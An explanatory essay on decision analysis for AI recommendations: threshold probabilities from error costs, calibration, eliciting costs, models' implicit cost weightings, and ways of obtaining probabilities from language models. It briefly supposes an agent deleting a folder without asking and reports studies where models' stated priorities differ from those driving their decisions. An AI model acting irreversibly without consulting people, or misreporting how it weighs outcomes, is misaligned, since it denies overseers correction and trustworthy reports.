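# Decision analysis for AI recommendations: quantifying confidence and testing predictions before acting

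## What an AI recommendation contains and what it leaves out

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The analyst lists the possible actions, estimates the probability of each event that could change the result, assigns a number to how bad each possible result would be, and compares the actions on those figures. Companies, hospitals and government agencies have used it since the 1960s. It can now also be applied to actions recommended by AI systems, because a recommendation depends on a probability and on how bad each result would be, but usually leaves both out.

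A doctor in an emergency department has examined a man and must either admit him or send him home. An AI system processes his record and outputs "Discharge this patient." That recommendation combines a prediction that he will probably not deteriorate at home with a judgement of how bad it would be to admit him unnecessarily, compared with sending him home to deteriorate with nobody there to catch it. If the doctor disagrees, she cannot tell from the recommendation whether the system has the risk wrong, or has it right but gives a missed deterioration less weight than she would.

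Two advisers can agree that the man has a 10% chance of deteriorating and still make different recommendations. The first thinks a missed deterioration is 19 times as bad as an unneeded admission. The second, whose hospital has patients waiting on trolleys, thinks it is 5 times as bad. If an unneeded admission counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0, the first adviser calculates an expected harm of 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 for sending him home and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for admitting him, so she recommends admission. The second calculates 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 for sending him home and the same 0.9 for admitting him, so he recommends discharge. Neither has made a mistake. A blood test might change their 10% estimate, but it will not settle their disagreement about how bad a missed deterioration would be.

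Most of the vocabulary of decision analysis is already in that example. The actions are to admit or to discharge. The uncertain event is deterioration. An outcome is an action together with what then happens, so there are four outcomes here, each with its cost. The expected cost of an action is

expected cost = sum over its outcomes of (probability of the outcome × cost of the outcome)

and the rule is to take the action for which this is lowest. Many authors write of utility, which is the same scale turned upside down: the lowest expected cost and the highest expected utility pick out the same action. The units measure how bad an outcome is for whoever has to live with it, and money is often a poor stand-in for that. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that people who buy insurance are not minimising the money they expect to lose.

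### The costs inside a recommendation

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated prediction from the weighing of consequences in current AI systems. They started from an earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, told people with life-threatening conditions to see someone within a day or two. On 576 written cases, 64 of them clear emergencies, the service sent only 48% of the emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of the other cases. One possible explanation is that it did not know enough medicine.

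To check, Yamin and colleagues asked several language models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, without mentioning the consequences of a wrong decision, and in a separate query asked for a recommendation. Given one emergency and one non-emergency at random, the models gave the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. The researchers then used both sets of answers to work out how serious each model behaved as though a missed emergency was, compared with an unneeded referral. A model that refers patients even when it gives a low probability of an emergency is treating a missed emergency as much more serious. When they told GPT-5-mini, which the service reportedly ran on, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unneeded referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%.

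So a good part of the failure, though probably not all of it, seems to have been in the weighing. A change of costs alone should have brought some extra false alarms, but unneeded referrals did not rise, which suggests that the original decisions were also somewhat inconsistent. The service itself could not be rerun either, because that version is gone and its configuration was never public.

What a hospital should worry about more, I think it is fair to say on this evidence, is the spread between models.

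Across 18 configurations (six models, each at three reasoning settings), the unstated weight given to safety ranged from moderate to strong, and it shifted even when only the amount of reasoning changed. A hospital that switches models or raises the reasoning setting may therefore change its admission policy without anyone deciding to.

Asking the system for its costs does not solve this problem. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, found that the cost ratios models reported did not match the ratios implied by their decisions. Similarly, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that models almost always acknowledged what a patient said mattered to them, but often did not materially change the recommendation. Instructing the models to list the patient's values first made their recommendations less responsive to those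 values. An acknowledgement of the patient's wishes is therefore weak evidence that those wishes affected the advice.

Weighing the possible outcomes also requires deciding whose values to use. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy, short but not abnormally so, who might take growth hormone. They told it to answer as his doctor, as the insurance company and as his parents, and the answer depended on the role. The boy may think two extra centimetres are worth years of injections even if the insurer does not. A model given no role still has default priorities. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which used 50 clinical dilemmas, found that leading models differed substantially in the values they put first.

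### Where decision analysis came from

The separation of beliefs from values is about a century old. Frank Ramsey showed, in essays published in 1931, that a person's choices among gambles reveal both how likely she thinks events are and how much she wants the outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms should maximise expected utility when the probabilities are known, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where they are not. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces how the theory was then put into practice. At Harvard Business School, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer applied it to business problems. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he began drawing decision trees because his students were bright but knew little mathematics. Ronald Howard of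 Stanford named the field "decision analysis" in a 1966 paper. According to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four of his colleagues, a question at a General Electric seminar prompted him, when someone asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste.

In 1953 Maurice Allais challenged the axioms with a set of choices on which many people, Savage included, violate them. Savage reconsidered his choices and kept the axioms. Like him, decision analysts have largely kept expected utility as their standard for giving advice, and they leave it to psychologists to describe how far people depart from it.

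Arithmetic is a small part of decision analysis in practice. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, complained that people who equate the discipline with decision trees are "confusing surgery with the scalpel", since most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results. Phillips's *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. For 11 months the board had rejected every proposal to redesign it. Phillips interviewed the managers, built a tree with 50 paths and helped them agree on probabilities. The redesign came out ahead. Board members disputed several of the figures, so the meeting tried their alternatives one by one and found that keeping the old product came out ahead only if three changes were made at once. No member believed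 all three, and the board approved the redesign. The members never agreed on the inputs, but they could see that their disagreements did not affect the choice. A bare recommendation such as "Discharge this patient" can't be tested this way because it gives no figures to change.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A system that shows a probability can still be wrong in several ways. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients like the man in the emergency department, 100 will deteriorate.

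Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A system that always answers "will not deteriorate" is right about 900 of the 1,000, so it is 90% accurate, but it misses every patient who needed a bed. The same problem appears in real data. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compared a statistical model with physicians over 1,986 patient-days in intensive care and found that the two agreed on 84.5% of those days. But the physicians kept the patient on 1,777 of the days, so a rule that never discharged anyone would have agreed with them 89.5% of the time. The model still seemed to contain useful information. Patients whom physicians discharged against its prediction had about twice the risk of an adverse outcome within 72 hours (relative risk 2.23, with a wide 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.9).

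Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a system gives 200 patients a 30% chance of deteriorating and about 60 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. The idea applies to people too. When Raiffa and his colleagues asked engineers and marketing specialists for ranges that should contain the true figure half the time, the ranges contained it about a third of the time.

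Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the patients who will deteriorate than to those who will not. A system can have perfect discrimination without being well calibrated, or the reverse. If it gives all 1,000 patients 10%, it is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them do deteriorate, but it has no discrimination and cannot help anyone choose whom to admit. If it gives 3% to each of those 100 and 1% to everybody else, it discriminates perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Even the cautious adviser, taking 3% at face value, would send all 100 home, because the expected loss is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 for sending a patient home and 0.97 for admission.

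Good ranking is therefore not enough when somebody intends to act on a predicted probability. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that researchers report discrimination (ranking) more often than calibration, although poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. The triage models that Yamin and colleagues tested had excellent ranking but, in most cases, poorly calibrated probabilities.

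### Trusting a system, relying on it, and whether it deserves trust

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A doctor who feels confident in the discharge system trusts it, whatever she does with its advice. The system is trustworthy if, when it predicts a 30% chance of an outcome, that outcome occurs in about 30% of such patients at this hospital, whether or not anyone there believes the prediction. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) takes this distinction from philosophy and psychology, and adds that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. For example, a system may deserve trust about chest infections but not about strokes.

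Reliance is what a person does with a system's advice in a particular case. A doctor relies on an AI system when she sends a patient home because of its output. She can do so without trusting it, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out; at four in the morning, with no colleague to ask, she may have little choice. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows good advice and resists bad advice. A count of how often she follows the advice is of little use by itself, since she might be following good and bad advice alike.

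Some philosophers would not apply the word "trust" to machines at all. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means relying on their good will, as distinct from their dependable habits. If she is right, this kind of trust is not appropriate for AI systems. A doctor still has to decide, however, whether to rely on the output for a particular patient.

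### The kinds of system

Three kinds of system produce such recommendations. Statistical classifiers learn from past cases and return a number for one fixed question, as the intensive-care model does. Their designers can choose to show the number. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* describes a model built to output calibrated probabilities instead of labels, so that surgeons would see the uncertainty. Views about the downsides of each option can still influence such a model. This one was judged by its agreement with expert recommendations (82%, against 73% for usual care), and an expert's recommendation already includes the expert's view of those downsides.

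Large language models, such as the GPT and Claude families, answer almost any question in text but give a probability only if someone asks for one. Their developers train them to predict the next word, then adjust them using people's example answers and rankings. This adjustment is one way that unstated values enter their recommendations. Yu and colleagues note that only about 40 contractors provided the answers and rankings for InstructGPT, an early model of this type.

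Agents are systems, now usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks over many steps by running programs, editing files or sending messages. An agent may act without ever stating a recommendation. Deleting a folder as unused, for example, in effect treats the chance that somebody needs the files as too small to justify the trouble of asking first.

The analyst first sets out the choices and their costs, then gets a probability from the system and checks and corrects it, so that someone can decide whether to act, hand the case over or find out more. That person needs to see the remaining uncertainty in a usable form. Before anyone relies on the system, its predictions and the effects of following them need testing, with more testing when more is at stake.

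## Setting out the choices, the costs and the threshold for acting

The doctor in the emergency department can admit the man or send him home, and he will either deteriorate or not. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes. Write c_FP for the cost of a needless admission (a false positive) and c_FN for the cost of a missed deterioration (a false negative), and count correct decisions as 0. If p is the probability that he will deteriorate, then

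expected cost of admitting him = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of sending him home = p × c_FN

Admission costs no more than discharge when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides turns this into c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the doctor should admit him when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the risk above which acting has the lower expected cost. For the adviser who counts a missed deterioration as 19 and a needless admission as 1, it is 1/20, or 5%. For her colleague, who counts a missed deterioration as 5, it is 1/6, or about 17%. The man's 10% risk lies between the two, which is why they disagreed about him. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 1,900 and 100 would also give 5%.

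A patient who deteriorates on a ward still suffers, even if admitting them was the correct decision. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version of the model that Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine, which assigns a value to all four outcomes. The threshold is then H / (H + B), where H is how much worse off treatment leaves a healthy patient and B is how much better off it leaves a sick one. So c_FN should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If admission prevented half the harm of a deterioration, c_FN would be 9.5 and the threshold would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

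### The threshold applied to 1,000 patients

Suppose a calibrated AI system sorts the hospital's 1,000 patients into three bands, at the cautious adviser's costs of 1 and 19.

| Band | Patients | Deteriorate | Risk | Cost of sending all home | Cost of admitting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | 380 | 720 |
| Middle | 212 | 50 | 23.6% | 950 | 162 |
| High | 48 | 30 | 62.5% | 570 | 18 |

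The middle and high bands are above 5%, so the hospital admits patients in those bands and sends patients in the low band home. That policy costs 380 + 162 + 18 = 560 units. It makes the right decision for 80% of patients.

To make more correct decisions, a hospital could admit only patients who are more likely than not to deteriorate, which here means only the high band. It would then be right about 91.2% of patients, but it would miss 70 deteriorations instead of 20. Its total cost would be 1,348 units, compared with 900 for ignoring the AI and admitting everyone. Accuracy is misleading here because it counts a missed deterioration and a wasted bed as one error each, and a 50% threshold is right only when those two mistakes are equally bad.

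Language models and classifiers often use that 50% threshold by default, because they return the most likely answer. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, tested this default on phishing emails, assigning a cost of 20 to a missed attack and 1 to a false alarm. For one model, Laya english, taking the most likely answer cost 49,240 per 10,000 decisions, while choosing the action with the lowest expected cost reduced this to 3,820. Flagging every email would have cost 4,860, achieving nearly all of that reduction without a model. For another model, JEV 1.13.0, taking the most likely answer cost less (3,200 against 4,820), though the difference was within the margin of error. The threshold rule guarantees the lowest expected cost only if the probabilities are right.

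### Getting the costs from people

Few doctors can say how many times worse one mistake is than another. An easier question is how many patients they would treat to catch one case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Nine of the 10 are needless, so he is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, and his threshold is 10%. The equivalent answer for the hospital is 20 admissions to catch one deterioration. If a doctor finds this question hard, an interviewer can start from the extremes. Nobody would biopsy at a 1% risk or refuse to at 99%, so the interviewer raises the low figure and lowers the high one until the doctor is no longer sure.

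*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* describes an interview in which physicians rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. The paper's two hypothetical physicians rate the first mistake at 50 and 70. If both rated the second at 10, their thresholds for treating would be 10/60 (17%) and 10/80 (12.5%).

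A group can set the action threshold together. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) worked with groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Each group listed every harm of acting needlessly and of failing to act when needed, then reworded the list until no two items overlapped. After a discussion, each student divided 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of needless action. For starting treatment against drug-resistant tuberculosis, four groups arrived at thresholds of 50 to 53%. For switching HIV patients to a second-line treatment, one group arrived at 24% and another at 42%, which means the first group judged a missed switch about three times as bad as a needless one, while the second judged it only 1.4 times as bad.

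The threshold also depends on how people are asked. Jacobs and colleagues gave written cases to two of the tuberculosis classes and inferred a threshold of 36% from their decisions. There is no independent standard for judging which figure is correct, so an elicited threshold is better treated as the middle of a range than as a measurement.

A subtler mistake is to count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and might take a drug to prevent another. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of recurrences and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk of recurrence is above 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%. If an analyst uses a 10% recurrence risk as the probability and also includes it in the cost of leaving the patient untreated, the threshold becomes 0.02 / (0.80 × 0.10) = 25%, which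 is ten times too high. In the hospital example the AI predicts deterioration itself, so the 19 units must be the full cost of a deterioration that happens, not reduced for the chance that it won't. The threshold also depends on the patient's priorities. For someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, it doubles to 5%.

### Who should set them

Public bodies already set thresholds for whole populations. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, weighed the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people and used a 3% risk of cancer as the threshold for most urgent referrals. Its previous guideline used various thresholds, few of them below 5%. A 3% threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as making a needless referral (97 / 3).

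A single threshold suits some patients badly. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue that thresholds built into diagnostic AI are ethically problematic because patients differ in how they regard the two kinds of error. Yamin and colleagues, writing on emergency triage, likewise see no universally correct set of costs, since a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably differ, as may a public payer and an anxious parent. They recommend that a system that has not been given the priorities should ask for them, or apply a cautious default and state what it is.

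Different mistakes often harm different people. The man in the emergency department bears most of the harm if he is sent home and deteriorates, while other patients wait longer if he takes a bed he did not need. This is a reason for the hospital, which can see the queue, to set the default threshold, and for the doctor to be able to adjust it for a patient with unusual priorities. A software supplier is poorly placed to do either, yet it chooses the threshold whenever its product shows only "admit" or "discharge".

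### Checking whether the disagreement matters

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see when the best action changes. If a missed deterioration costs k units, then in the low band admitting everyone costs 720 and sending everyone home costs 20 × k, so the two are equal at k = 36. In the middle band the costs are 162 and 50 × k, which are equal at k = 3.24. Admitting only the upper two bands therefore has the lowest total cost for any k between 3.24 and 36. The two advisers set k at 19 and 5, so they would choose the same policy, even though they disagree about a man whose risk is known to be exactly 10%.

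The probabilities can be varied in the same way. At the original costs, admitting the low band would become worthwhile only if it had 37 deteriorations instead of 20. A hospital could reasonably leave the argument about k unsettled and check whether the figure of 20 is reliable.

Vickers and colleagues thought it unreasonable to demand more than a 20% risk before agreeing to a prostate biopsy, so they compared policies only up to that threshold. In their hypothetical data, using a prediction model was the best policy at every threshold they compared except those below 2 or 3%, where biopsying everyone was better. Doctors who disagree about the right threshold can still agree to use the model if all their thresholds are in the range where it was best.

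### More actions, irreversible harm and uncertain probabilities

With more than two actions, the analyst writes down a cost for each action under each possible event and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the hospital can also send a patient home with a monitor. This costs 0.3 if he stays well and 6 if he deteriorates, because help arrives later than it would on a ward. Comparing the three expected costs gives two thresholds for his risk of deteriorating, about 2.3% and about 10.4%. The hospital sends him home without a monitor below the first, sends him home with one between the two, and admits him above the second. The man the advisers disagreed about has a 10% risk, so the cautious adviser would now send him home with a monitor. Medicine has long used a similar pair of thresholds. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* credits Pauker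 and colleagues (1980) with a lower threshold for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test. Costs can also depend on how far off the answer is. For sorting customer requests by urgency, *TypedBench* set a cost of 2 for each level too low and 1 for each level too high.

Expected cost treats a 1% chance of losing 100 units as equal to a certain loss of 1 unit, but people often don't value money this way. Suppose a firm with £100,000 in reserve can spend £1,200 on a check that would prevent a £90,000 fraud. In pounds, the check is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 1.3%. But the fraud would leave the firm with only £10,000. If the owner values outcomes by the logarithm of the money left, a common way to represent risk aversion, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. She is still applying the same rule, but measuring costs on a different scale. That scale already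 reflects her caution, so lowering the threshold again "to be safe" would count it twice.

The costs should also include irreversible harm, measured by the value of the choices it removes. In the HIV case that Jacobs and colleagues used, an unnecessary switch to second-line treatment left the patient with fewer options later. Suppose an AI agent is considering whether to delete a folder. If keeping an unused folder wastes 0.1 hours and deleting a needed one destroys 500 hours of work, the agent should delete only when it is more than 99.98% sure that nobody needs the files. If a backup allows anyone to restore them in half an hour, the threshold falls to about 83%, so making an action reversible can help more than improving the prediction.

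Sometimes the probability is known only as a range. Suppose a patient's risk is between 1 and 6%. One approach is to average over the range. If every value is equally plausible, the average is 3.5%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the doctor sends him home. Another approach, known as maxmin expected utility, is to choose the action with the best worst case. The expected loss could be as high as 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 if he is sent home, but at most 0.99 if he is admitted, so the doctor admits him. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also mentions a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which two acceptable options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. On that view, the calculation may leave both actions open, and the doctor has to choose on other grounds. If the whole range falls on one side of the threshold,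 as 7 to 12% does, all of these approaches recommend the same action.

### Values that resist numbers

Many people dislike weighing a death against a wasted bed, and some refuse to. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 adults in the UK to choose repeatedly between two screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in how many deaths they prevented and how many people they harmed, for example through false alarms or unnecessary treatment. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms. About two thirds mostly chose screening, and the researchers estimated that this group would accept it with a probability of 76 to 92% even if it brought only harm. Members of the public who helped to design the survey had recommended leaving the harms out.

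The usual reply is that decisions imply a number even when nobody states one. A hospital that admits patients with a 10% risk of deterioration and discharges those with a 4% risk is acting as though a missed deterioration were between 9 and 24 times as bad as a needless admission. Vickers and colleagues make a related point about prediction models. If a model gives a man a 40% risk of cancer and nobody can say whether that is high or low, nobody can use the figure to decide on a biopsy.

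This reply is right about policies that are applied consistently, but it is weaker as an account of what people value. A hospital whose doctors discharge one patient at 10% and admit another at 4% has no single threshold, and nobody has endorsed a figure that is merely inferred from past habits. The screening enthusiasts may also want something that the survey did not list, such as reassurance. Once someone names a missing value, the analyst can often add it to the costs, but some values work better as limits on the available actions. If a competent patient refuses admission, the hospital should remove that option before calculating anything, instead of assigning a number to his consent.

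### The costs implicit in a language model's choices

The same inference works on AI systems. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* applied it to GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. As in the triage study, the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate queries, but here a model could also defer. They then looked for the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions, assuming that

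probability of choosing an action ∝ exp(−expected cost of that action)

so that cheaper actions are more likely but not certain. Only the ratios between the costs can be recovered this way.

The fitted costs, combined with the stated probabilities, reproduced 61 to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models gave when asked for their general priorities reproduced only 24 to 58%. When the prompt included a probability, the models became much more consistent (85 to 100%), but their implicit costs also changed. They deferred less, as though deferring now had a higher cost. A hospital that gives a model a better risk estimate may therefore change the model's priorities by accident.

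Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. In a minority of cases, it moved them in the wrong direction. In later triage experiments by Yamin and colleagues, newer models followed the requested cost ratios more accurately. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as asked, particularly when the ratio was extreme, and the smallest models hardly moved with reasoning switched off. A hospital can avoid this problem by asking the model only for a probability and applying the threshold itself.

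Any inference from a model's choices to how it weighs errors depends on the probability it states. A model might admit a patient because it estimates his risk at 10% and treats a missed deterioration as at least 9 times as bad as a needless admission, or because it estimates his risk at 50% and treats the two as equally bad. Helzner showed in simulations that a realistic number of choices, without other evidence, barely separates these explanations. If the stated probability differs from the one the model uses to decide, the inferred weights will be wrong.

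### Training models to apply stated costs

Small models can fail even when the prompt states the costs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, of the kind an organisation might run on its own computers. They took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and wrote them out as prose. One case is a student who has passed none of his courses. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. The prompt gives the two costs but not this threshold.

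The researchers first asked each model for the probability without mentioning costs. Then they kept the evidence fixed and tried five pairs of costs and eight wordings, which presented the same decision as, for example, an insurance purchase, a bet or a plain ratio of losses. Each time, the model had to give a probability and choose an action. This separates two errors that a simple score would combine: changing the probability because the stakes changed, and choosing an action that does not follow from the stated probability.

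Both were common. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, and the larger models were barely better. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowance for random variation. (Frontier models are more coherent, though not perfectly so.)

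The researchers then trained the models further (fine-tuning) on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the action that followed from it. Training on short answers reduced both errors in every model. On subjects the models had not seen, their decisions followed from the stated probabilities almost as often as on familiar ones, but mentioning the costs shifted those probabilities two to three times as much. New wordings mainly hurt the decisions and hardly affected the probabilities. When training had left out a whole type of wording, 16 to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Training the models to write out the calculation brought the error below 2% on familiar wordings for the three best models, but those models had erred only 5 to 8% of the time when simply asked to reason. On unfamiliar types of wording, three of the six models did worse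 than before this training. They seem to have learned the arithmetic better than how to find the costs in a new description.

In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the student's case, for example, they replaced the cost of providing the support needlessly with a statement that the support takes about 45 minutes to carry out. No threshold exists without that cost, so the right answer is to give a probability, name what is missing and decline to decide. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11 to 43% of prompts. After training on short answers, one model did so in 85% of prompts and the other five in at least 93%.

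The models trained to detect missing costs made worse decisions when no costs were missing, misapplying the costs in 12 to 27% of complete cases. So the researchers used one model to check whether all the costs were there and passed complete cases to another trained only to decide. This gave the best overall results for five of the six models, with 88 to 99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish. "Correctly" here means consistently with the model's own probability estimate. The training never used the student's actual outcome, so a model could pass every test even if its estimate was badly wrong.

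## Getting a probability from an AI system

The threshold rule compares a patient's risk with 5%, or whatever threshold follows from how bad each possible error is, so the user has to ask the system for the probability of the event rather than its confidence in a recommendation. A language model that correctly applied the cautious adviser's weighting of the errors would recommend admitting a man with a 10% risk, and it could be 99% confident in that recommendation. A doctor who weighs the errors differently can't use the 99% and needs the 10% risk instead. For a diagnosis or a factual question, the useful number is the probability that the system's answer is right, which most of the research has measured.

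*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares most available methods by the access they need and what they cost to run.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | The classifier's numerical output | One run |
| Probabilities of the next words | The model's token probabilities | One run |
| Stated probability | Text output only | About one run |
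| Agreement among samples | Text output only | One run per sample |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | About one run, after training the probe |
| Training the model to report confidence | The ability to train the model | One run, after training the model |

### Classifier scores

A classifier returns a score for each case, often between 0 and 1. Whether that score is close to a true probability depends largely on how engineers trained the classifier. Many use a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. The Brier score is an example. If a patient's true risk is 30% and the classifier reports q, the expected penalty is

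0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, the expected Brier score is lowest when the model reports 30%, and reporting 90% would raise it from 0.21 to 0.57. According to *ConfTuner* (2025), this is why classifiers trained with the Brier score tend to become calibrated without separate training in confidence. A classifier's score takes little compute to produce, but it covers only one question and can mislead when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

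### The probabilities of a language model's words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or the letter of an option, its probability can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, analysts often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that answers do not score lower just for being long. In a variant called P(True), the analyst shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) did this by requesting the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which a hospital can do only if its supplier discloses them.

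Token probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model assigned a low probability to the first token, "Ant", but the rest of the phrase was almost inevitable after that, so the average probability was 0.754.

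The same answer can also score very differently depending on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. Answers had an average token score of 0.149 when placed after the bare question and 0.732 when placed in the prompt that had originally produced them. A threshold chosen with one prompt is therefore unsafe to use with another.

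### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the system, "What is the probability that this patient will deteriorate?" or "How confident are you in this answer, from 0 to 100?" This works with any language model, including those that return only text.

However, many models give high confidence numbers to almost every answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in 15,000 answers, and 13,121 of the replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models choose between answering, for 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, and passing for 0. Passing scores better on average only if the chance of being right is below two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. The different ways of asking also ranked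 the answers differently. Scores from a percentage, a five-word scale and the option to pass had rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same multiple-choice answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked for it. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. Models can still be poor at checking other people's answers, however. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, average confidence was only about 6 points higher for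 correct answers than for plausible wrong ones.

If token probabilities are available, an analyst can get a finer-grained confidence estimate from the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first digit after "0." is 8 with probability 60% and 5 with probability 40%. Using the midpoint of each digit's range, 0.85 and 0.55, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.73.

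### Sampling many answers

A doctor could ask a language model ten times for the most likely cause of a man's chest pain, with the randomness setting (the temperature) above zero so that the answers can vary. Suppose four answers are "heart attack", three are "myocardial infarction", two are "angina" and one is "pulmonary embolism". If only identical wording counts as agreement, "heart attack" has 40% support. But "myocardial infarction" means the same thing, so seven of the ten answers agree.

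*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out a standard way to automate this grouping. A second, smaller language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. A group's share is its size divided by the number of samples, which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 here. The largest share can serve as the confidence, or the analyst can summarise all the shares as the semantic entropy:

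H = −(sum over groups of share × log share)

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and log 10 when all ten differ in meaning. In this example it is 0.80 using natural logarithms, or 35% of its maximum.

The 70% estimates how often this model gives that answer at that temperature, not the man's chance of having had a heart attack. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since a true share anywhere from about 40 to 90% could easily produce seven out of ten. A model can also repeat a mistake. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose vague symptoms, such as fever, could equally be flu, a cold or pneumonia. The model answers "flu" almost every time because it is biased towards common illnesses. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that a repeated false answer falls into a single group and so looks certain. *The Confidence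 Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, where the method scored only 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Disagreement among samples can also mislead. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) notes that varied answers need not mean low confidence. If a doctor asks for a drug that lowers blood pressure, ten samples could name ten suitable drugs. With agents, it is also difficult to group equivalent actions. Lin and colleagues observe that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same command may have a different effect once the environment has changed.

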